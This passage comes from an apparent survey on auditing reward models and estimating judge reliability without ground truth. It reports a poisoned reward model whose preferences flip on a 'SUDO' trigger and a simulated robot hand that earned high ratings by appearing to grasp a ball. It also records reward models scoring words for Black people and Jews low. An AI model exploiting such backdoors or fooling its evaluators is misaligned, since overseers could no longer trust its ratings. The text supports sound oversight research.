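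The random control shows that discarding data didn't cause the improvement by itself, but the win rates come from only one training run of each kind. The method also needs ratings to locate the centres, and a flawed answer that resembles the rated ones would still pass.

### Training a generator to find failures

The methods so far either use suspicious texts that happen to arrive or create them by editing existing texts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to write new ones. The search targets the preference model under test and uses a second preference model for comparison.

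The generator gets a higher reward when the target model's score for an answer is high and the second model's score is very low. Rewarding any disagreement wouldn't be enough, because scores of 9 and 6 differ but may both indicate a good answer. The developers keep an answer only if the models' uncertainty about it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the original generator's outputs. If the uncertainties are normally distributed, about one in 40 of those original outputs would pass this filter. The answers that pass become training data meant to correct the target.

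This search resembles the optimisation that the preference model will face in use, so it can find flaws that random testing would almost never reach. But the generator gets no reward for writing an answer that both models overrate, so the search misses the errors they share. When the models disagree, the second model may be the one that is wrong. If it gives lists low scores and the target gives them high scores, the search will produce good lists and the next round of training will teach the target to score them lower. People could check a random sample of the answers found to measure how often the second model is wrong.

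### Scoring every possible one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched a very small space exhaustively, so they didn't have to choose where to look. They used ten preference models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

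One of the models gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", as most people would expect. Its lowest-scoring answers included "pathologist" and a word for Black people, alongside words for killers and massacres.

When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing ever, most models' scores separated positive words more finely than negative words, but on average the reverse was true when they asked for the worst thing. The scores for the two questions also weren't opposites, since many tokens scored badly as answers to both. In most models, common words scored higher than rare ones. For the "worst" question, eight of the ten models still showed this effect after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

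They then compared the models with people, using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Its data contain 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while two models did so for about 78%. The models agreed with each other more than with people, as one would expect if the models share errors.

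Some of the gap has other causes. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a different question than the models did. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320, but that difference could easily come from different interpretations of the task. The gap for "Black people", which ranked about 200th for visitors and around 6,600th for the models, is harder to explain away.

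In a further search with one model, the word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A penalty for any mention of the group fits both results better than a learned negative rating of the group, which should have made the word score well as an answer to "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness causes such effects, because labellers often reject hateful texts that mention such groups.

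For one model and one question, this search scores every possible one-token answer, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 16 billion two-token answers and 2 × 10^15 three-token answers. At 10,000 scores a second, scoring all the two-token answers would take 19 days, and scoring all the three-token answers would take about 6,600 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a method that repeatedly makes token swaps that should raise or lower the score. It found strange, often ungrammatical sequences with many emojis, but it may have missed more extreme ones.

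Even with a complete list of scores, someone still has to decide which ones are wrong. Some errors also don't matter for a given domain statement. If the statement covers cooking answers from a named generator, a high score for a string of emojis that the generator would never write isn't a counterexample.

### What a clean result is worth

The table compares the methods. The third column gives what each of them relies on to call a score wrong or suspicious.

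| Method | Signal | Reference needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by Zang and colleagues | Drop in confidence after a fixed edit | Old labels that still hold after the edit | Errors present before the edit, and combinations of edits |
| Detector in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Internal features active in edited pairs | The same, plus examples of each kind of edit | Stable but wrong preferences |
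| Sensitivity score of Liu and colleagues | Change in the score gap without surface features | Old labels and edits that keep the content | Rejected responses, and pairs with no valid edit |
| Bayesian uncertainty | How loosely the training data fix a score | Old labels | Consistent labelling errors and confident extrapolation |
| Distance used by Miao and colleagues | Distance from the original generator's outputs | Acceptable original outputs | Flaws that the compressed representation omits |
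| Distance used by Huo and colleagues | Distance from rated responses | Ratings on six qualities | Flawed answers that resemble rated ones |
| Adversarial generator | High score from one model, low from another | The second model | Errors that both models share |
| Token search by Christian and colleagues | Score of every one-token answer | A human ranking or a reader's judgement | Longer answers and other questions |

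One confirmed error refutes the claim that a model is always right in some region, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it. Such a search supports a stated error rate only under extra assumptions. Checking 3,000 randomly chosen answers without finding an error can support a rate below one in 1,000, but a search doesn't choose answers at random. An adversarial generator that finds no errors in 3,000 attempts may have tried only variations of the same idea.

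Comparing the results of several searches can help a little in estimating how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Suppose one search finds 20 kinds of failure, another finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found half of what the first one found. If it also found half of all kinds of failure, there are about 60 in total, and about 20 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations. But it assumes that the searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Two searches that rely on the same labels will tend to find the same failures, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any failure that neither search can detect.

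Researchers can also plant a flaw and see whether a method finds it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a model whose training data was poisoned so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reverses its preferences. None of the ten edits in the audit by Zang and colleagues is designed to add that word, so the poisoned model could pass all ten tests. Scoring every one-token answer wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because the trigger is in the prompt. A classifier that used sparse features recognised pairs containing the trigger with 92.7% accuracy, but it had learned from examples that contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know about the flaw wouldn't have those examples.

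When a method finds no flaws, that result is more informative if we know how often the method finds planted ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of serious flaw, and a method finds 90% of planted flaws of that kind and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. This calculation is valid only if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Also, people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

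## What can stand in for missing ground truth?

To find a flaw in a preference model, a developer needs a reason from outside the model to call a score wrong. Outside evidence about preferences is expensive, and for some questions hardly any exists, so it matters how little is enough. Some methods use almost none and estimate the accuracy of several judges from how often they agree. Others start from an anchor, such as an exact verifier or a panel of experts, and are designed to get more out of a small amount of evidence.

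### Three judges without an answer key

Suppose three judges each pick the better answer in many pairs of answers, and nobody knows which picks are correct. The agreement score for two judges is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Suppose the score is 0.48 for judges 1 and 2, 0.36 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.48 for judges 2 and 3.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use such scores to work out how reliable each judge is. Count a vote for the first answer as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and code the correct answer in the same way. A judge's vote times the correct answer is +1 if the judge is right and −1 if not. The average of this product, a, is therefore the judge's accuracy minus its error rate, so a judge who is right 80% of the time has an a of 0.6. If the judges' errors are independent of each other and of which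 answer is correct, the agreement score of two judges equals the product of their a values:

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.36, a₂a₃ = 0.48

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.36. So a₁ is 0.6, which makes a₂ 0.8 and a₃ 0.6. The judges are right 80%, 90% and 80% of the time.

The equations also hold if all three signs change. The accuracies are then 20%, 10% and 20%, and every answer that seemed correct is wrong. This is the same reversal that makes Ann's love of tea look like a love of coffee. Fu and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the judges are better than random on average. If the errors are independent, five outside labels are also enough to show which solution is right. A judge with 90% accuracy gets at least three out of five pairs right 99% of the time, and a judge with 10% accuracy does so only 1% of the time.

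Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when the true response was unavailable. The EM algorithm alternates between estimating the true responses from the observers' reports and using those estimates to calculate each observer's error rates. The next estimates of the true responses give more weight to the observers who seem reliable.

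Hui and Walter worked out in 1980 how many medical tests this kind of estimate needs. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the rule by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts in the data. Each test has two unknowns: its sensitivity, the share of infected animals it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy animals it clears. The share of animals infected is also unknown, so three tests on one population involve seven unknowns. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results, and because the counts of these patterns add up to a known total, seven of the counts are independent. Two tests on two populations give six unknowns and six independent counts.

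*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions of the two-population design. The disease must be more common in one population than the other, the tests must be equally accurate in both, and their errors must be independent once we know whether an animal is infected. Equal accuracy would be a bold assumption for preference models, which we usually check on new text because they may be less accurate there.

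### Judges who make the same mistakes

Correlated errors can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose judge 3 is a copy of judge 1, so the agreement scores are 0.48, 1 and 0.48. The equations then give a₁ = a₃ = 1 and a₂ = 0.48. Judges 1 and 3 appear to be perfect, while judge 2, who is actually the best, appears to be right only 74% of the time.

Judges don't have to copy each other for this to happen. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that several tests may all detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. Similarly, judges tend to make more errors on difficult pairs. If each of three judges is right on 95% of the easy half and 65% of the difficult half, their true accuracy is 80%. The agreement score is 0.81 on easy pairs and 0.09 on difficult ones, for an average of 0.45, so the method estimates an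 accuracy of 84%.

Some correlations can be detected because they produce impossible results. If judges 1 and 3 each disagree with judge 2 on 10% of pairs, but never on the same pairs, the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, and judge 2 has an estimated accuracy of 102%. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) uses such algebraic failures to reject trios of judges whose errors are too correlated, but acknowledges that the method misses some correlations.

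In the worst case, nothing in the agreement scores shows that the estimates are wrong. Suppose all three judges try to pick the more confident answer and succeed 80%, 90% and 80% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose also that the more confident answer is the better one in 70% of pairs. The agreement scores are the same as in the first example, so the estimates are too, but the judges pick the better answer only 62%, 66% and 62% of the time. Adding more such judges wouldn't help, because scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge shares.

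A modest number of reliable outside labels would be enough to refute the claim that judge 2 is 90% accurate. On 50 random pairs, the estimate predicts 45 matches with the labels, but judge 2 would match about 33. Fifty labels are still far too few to certify an accuracy of 66% with any precision.

In medical testing, these assumptions can greatly change the estimate. In an example by Lewis and Torgerson, 200 subjects each took three tests. The estimated share of the population infected was 18.3% if the tests' errors were assumed to be independent, but 36.2% if two of the tests were allowed to be correlated in infected subjects. Each correlation adds an unknown, so the analysis also needed outside beliefs about the tests, including that the third never gives a false positive.

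Lewis and Torgerson recommend comparing several versions of the model and choosing the one that fits the data best, but they found very few studies that compared such estimates with the truth. In one of these, a model based on 666 observations and three imperfect tests estimated that 42% were infected, while a gold-standard test found 54%. The model also overestimated the tests' accuracy.

### Proving that some judge falls short

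Disagreement between two judges limits how accurate they can both be, whether or not their errors are correlated. If they give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 pairs, at least one of them is wrong on each of the 30. Together they make at least 30 errors, so at least one judge makes 15 or more and is right on at most 85% of the pairs.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The user sets a standard that every judge must meet. A program then checks every possible answer key, and the alarm sounds if no key would let all the judges meet the standard.

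*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies a logical consistency check to judgments of 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The benchmark's creators preferred the first answer in 5 pairs and the second in 10, and called 10 pairs ties. GPT-4 preferred the first in 4 and the second in 18, and called 3 ties. Suppose each judge has to be right on at least 70% of each kind of pair: those where the first answer is actually better, those where the second is, and true ties. GPT-4 chose the first answer only 4 times, so there can be at most 5 pairs where the first is better, because 4 is less than 70% of 6. By the same reasoning, the creators' 10 choices of the second answer allow at most 14 pairs where the second is better, and GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4 true ties. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 pairs,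 so at least one judge must fall below 70% on at least one kind of pair.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would sound for any standard above 46%, but that figure appears to be wrong. If the answer key had 6 pairs where the first answer is better, 15 where the second is better and 4 ties, both judges could be right on at least two-thirds of each kind, so these totals rule out only standards above two-thirds.

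The proof doesn't identify which judge fell short. Judges may also be very inaccurate without triggering the alarm if they agree on wrong answers. The version that uses only totals can even miss two judges who disagree on every pair, as long as their totals match. Comparing their verdicts pair by pair would catch that. The alarm also depends on the existence of a correct answer key. If both verdicts on a pair are reasonable, disagreement doesn't show that either judge made a mistake.

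Corrada-Emmanuel recommends applying the same logic to the human experts who supply answer keys. MT-Bench's experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. If two experts choose between two options and agree on 80% of pairs, they can't both be more than 90% accurate. Each could be as little as 10% accurate, so 90% is a ceiling rather than an estimate. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers should report such a ceiling whenever they publish an answer key based on experts who disagree.

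### One noisy anchor and two

When researchers use a stronger preference model as the anchor, its own errors look like an error that all the judges share. Let e be a panel's average error on an answer and η₁ the anchor's error. The researcher measures the difference between them, e − η₁. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the variance of this difference is

Var(e) + Var(η₁)

Afrin and Shihab remove the unwanted second term by using another anchor, whose error is η₂. They average the product of the two measured errors, (e − η₁)(e − η₂), over many answers. If e, η₁ and η₂ are independent, every term except e² averages to zero, which leaves Var(e). In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

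The simulation made the anchors independent, but real anchors may have the same bias as the judges. Suppose the panel's error is c + u, where c is a bias toward long answers, and the two anchors' errors are c + w₁ and c + w₂. The panel's measured errors against the anchors are then u − w₁ and u − w₂. Because c cancels, the method estimates only the variance of u. Three preference models with the same bias would therefore appear accurate simply by agreeing. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, as an exact verifier and a separate preference model do.

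Afrin and Shihab tested that combination on school mathematics problems, where a program can compare each final answer with the known one. The estimated variance of the panel's error was typically 0.017. But with only 80 pairs of solutions, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the resulting limits were no tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs. The test also can't show whether two imperfect anchors work, because the verifier makes no errors for a second anchor to correct.

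There is also a limit to how much labelling a developer can save by combining a cheap judge with a few reliable labels. Afrin and Shihab cite Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) on judges no more capable than the models they evaluate. The work's title puts the limit on what correcting such a judge's bias can achieve at "twice the data". A developer who would otherwise need 400 human labels would still need about 200.

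### Tasks with checkable answers

A confident tone doesn't affect the result when a program checks a sum, so such a program is an excellent anchor. But it works only for questions whose answers a program can check, and developers want to know whether a judge that does well on those questions can also be trusted with essays and personal advice.

There is some evidence that a preference model can't stand in for missing ground truth. Afrin and Shihab compared two preference models from different families as anchors. On school mathematics, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42. When there was a correct solution to choose, one model ranked a correct solution first on 73% of problems and the other on 66%. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so at least one model must be a poor guide to open-ended answers, although both were useful for mathematics.

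*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small language models' ratings with human ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.678 on factual questions, 0.506 on mathematics and 0.132 on writing. For LLaMA-3-8B, it was 0.592 on factual questions, 0.156 on writing and 0.026 on mathematics, so a model can agree with human ratings in one subject with checkable answers without agreeing in another. LLaMA-3-8B matched human ratings less well overall but was more consistent, giving the same rating all three times for 97.3% of responses. The low correlations for writing may partly reflect disagreement among the human raters, and larger models may do better.

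Failures on checkable tasks can be more informative than successes. A developer could write pairs of solutions in which the wrong one sounds more confident. If a judge often picks the wrong solution, its bias toward confidence can outweigh a plain error, and the bias will probably distort its comparisons of essays at least as much, because errors there are harder to see. If the judge picks the right solution, it may have worked out the answer itself, which it can't do when comparing two condolence letters.

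### Expert panels

Unlike a verifier, an expert panel can judge answers that no program can check, so the answers it judges can be drawn at random from everything a domain statement covers. If they are, the model's accuracy on those answers is evidence about its accuracy on the rest.

The evidence covers only the answers the panel can judge. Suppose the experts feel able to judge 90% of a random sample, and the model agrees with them on 84% of that part. Its overall accuracy would be 75.6% if it were wrong on everything they skipped, and 85.6% if it were right on all of it. The developer can state this range, with the usual allowance for sampling error, without assuming anything about the skipped answers. But if the experts can judge only 30% of the sample, the range runs from about 25% to 95%, which is too wide to be useful. That could easily happen with long technical answers, for which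 people most want a reliable judge.

A panel also has tastes and errors of its own. Professional chefs may disagree with home cooks about which recipe is better, so a claim about home cooks shouldn't be checked against chefs' verdicts. Similarly, Lewis and Torgerson point out that a medical test can be a gold standard in one population and unreliable in another. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent ones, which suggests that a larger panel won't remove every shared mistake.

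### Later outcomes

Another option is to wait and see what happens. A cook knows more about a recipe after dinner, and a programmer finds out in a month whether the code still works.

Lewis and Torgerson describe a case in which outcomes can correct a test. On a farm with 118 cattle in north-east England, where bovine tuberculosis is rare, one animal had a positive skin test, suggesting an infection rate of about 1%. If another animal then tests positive on a blood test that detects 90.9% of infected animals and gives a negative result for 96.5% of uninfected ones, the chance that it is infected is only 20%. Post-mortems support this estimate, since many cattle from such areas with positive blood tests show no evidence of infection.

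But post-mortems on animals that tested positive can't reveal how many infected animals tested negative. Chatbot developers have a similar problem, because users can act only on the answers they see. If a preference model chose those answers, the outcomes can show that the model overrated some of them, but not that it underrated the ones it rejected. Occasionally showing a randomly chosen answer would provide the missing evidence, though some users would get worse answers.

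Outcomes in one domain are also weak evidence about another where nobody observes the result. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice learns how that career goes, but not how the alternative would have gone. Even a good outcome may not be what the person wanted, as when a user passes an exam but would have preferred to understand the material.

### Judgement after deliberation

A developer can also give labellers more time. For example, they could make a quick choice on 200 random pairs and then spend an hour on each pair, with access to sources and arguments for both answers. The share of choices that stay the same shows how well ordinary labels predict considered ones. This comes close to what Xing calls the deliberative reward, but it costs much more than ordinary labelling.

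The method assumes that the hour spent hearing arguments brings people closer to their own preferences, but they may simply be persuaded by whoever argues best. To check this, several groups could consider the same pairs, with different people presenting the arguments to each group. If the groups reach different conclusions, either the presentation influenced them or they had no settled preference. If they agree, they may still share a misconception that nobody questioned.

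As with an expert panel, results on randomly chosen pairs extend to similar pairs that nobody considered at length, but not to answers that are still too technical for people to judge after an hour. On questions that are new to people, deliberation may also create the preference it was meant to reveal.

### What evaluators believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting ratings for evaluators' mistaken beliefs. It cites an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and rated it highly. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the high rating as approval of grasping.

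In Lang and Forré's theory, each behaviour has features to varying degrees, and a person attaches a value to each feature. The behaviour's true worth is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The person's rating is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly present they believe each feature to be.

For example, suppose an evaluator gives 12 points to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball and moved smoothly, and 10 to one in which she believes it grasped the ball but moved jerkily. Grasping is then worth 10 points to her and smooth movement 2. If the hand in the first video actually moved smoothly without grasping anything, its behaviour was worth only 2. But if she had believed that every video showed both features, we could infer only that they are worth 12 together. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the combinations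 of features she believes she sees span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination that can occur.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the features, how strongly each one is present and what the evaluator believed. If the developer doesn't know her beliefs, a high rating could also mean that she likes to see a hand in front of a ball. This is the trade-off between goals and mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can model beliefs exactly. They show that a rougher model can be enough if it can represent everything the exact one could, and suggest building it from large general-purpose AI models. The proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it.

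Beliefs are easier to check than preferences. A developer can ask an evaluator whether a simulated hand was holding a ball and compare her answer with the simulator's record. Evidence about beliefs and facts could therefore stand in for some of the missing evidence about preferences.

It could also reach cases that people can't judge. Lang and Forré mention an evaluator who can't tell whether a mathematical proof is correct. If her ratings of easy proofs show how much she values correctness, a developer could apply that value to a difficult proof once something else, such as a proof-checking program, has established whether it is correct. This works only if the difficult case has the same features as the easy ones and she values them in the same way. In Armstrong's example of the semi-sentient teddy bears, a complete record of the shareholders' beliefs about the bears wouldn't show whether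 they think it acceptable to make them.
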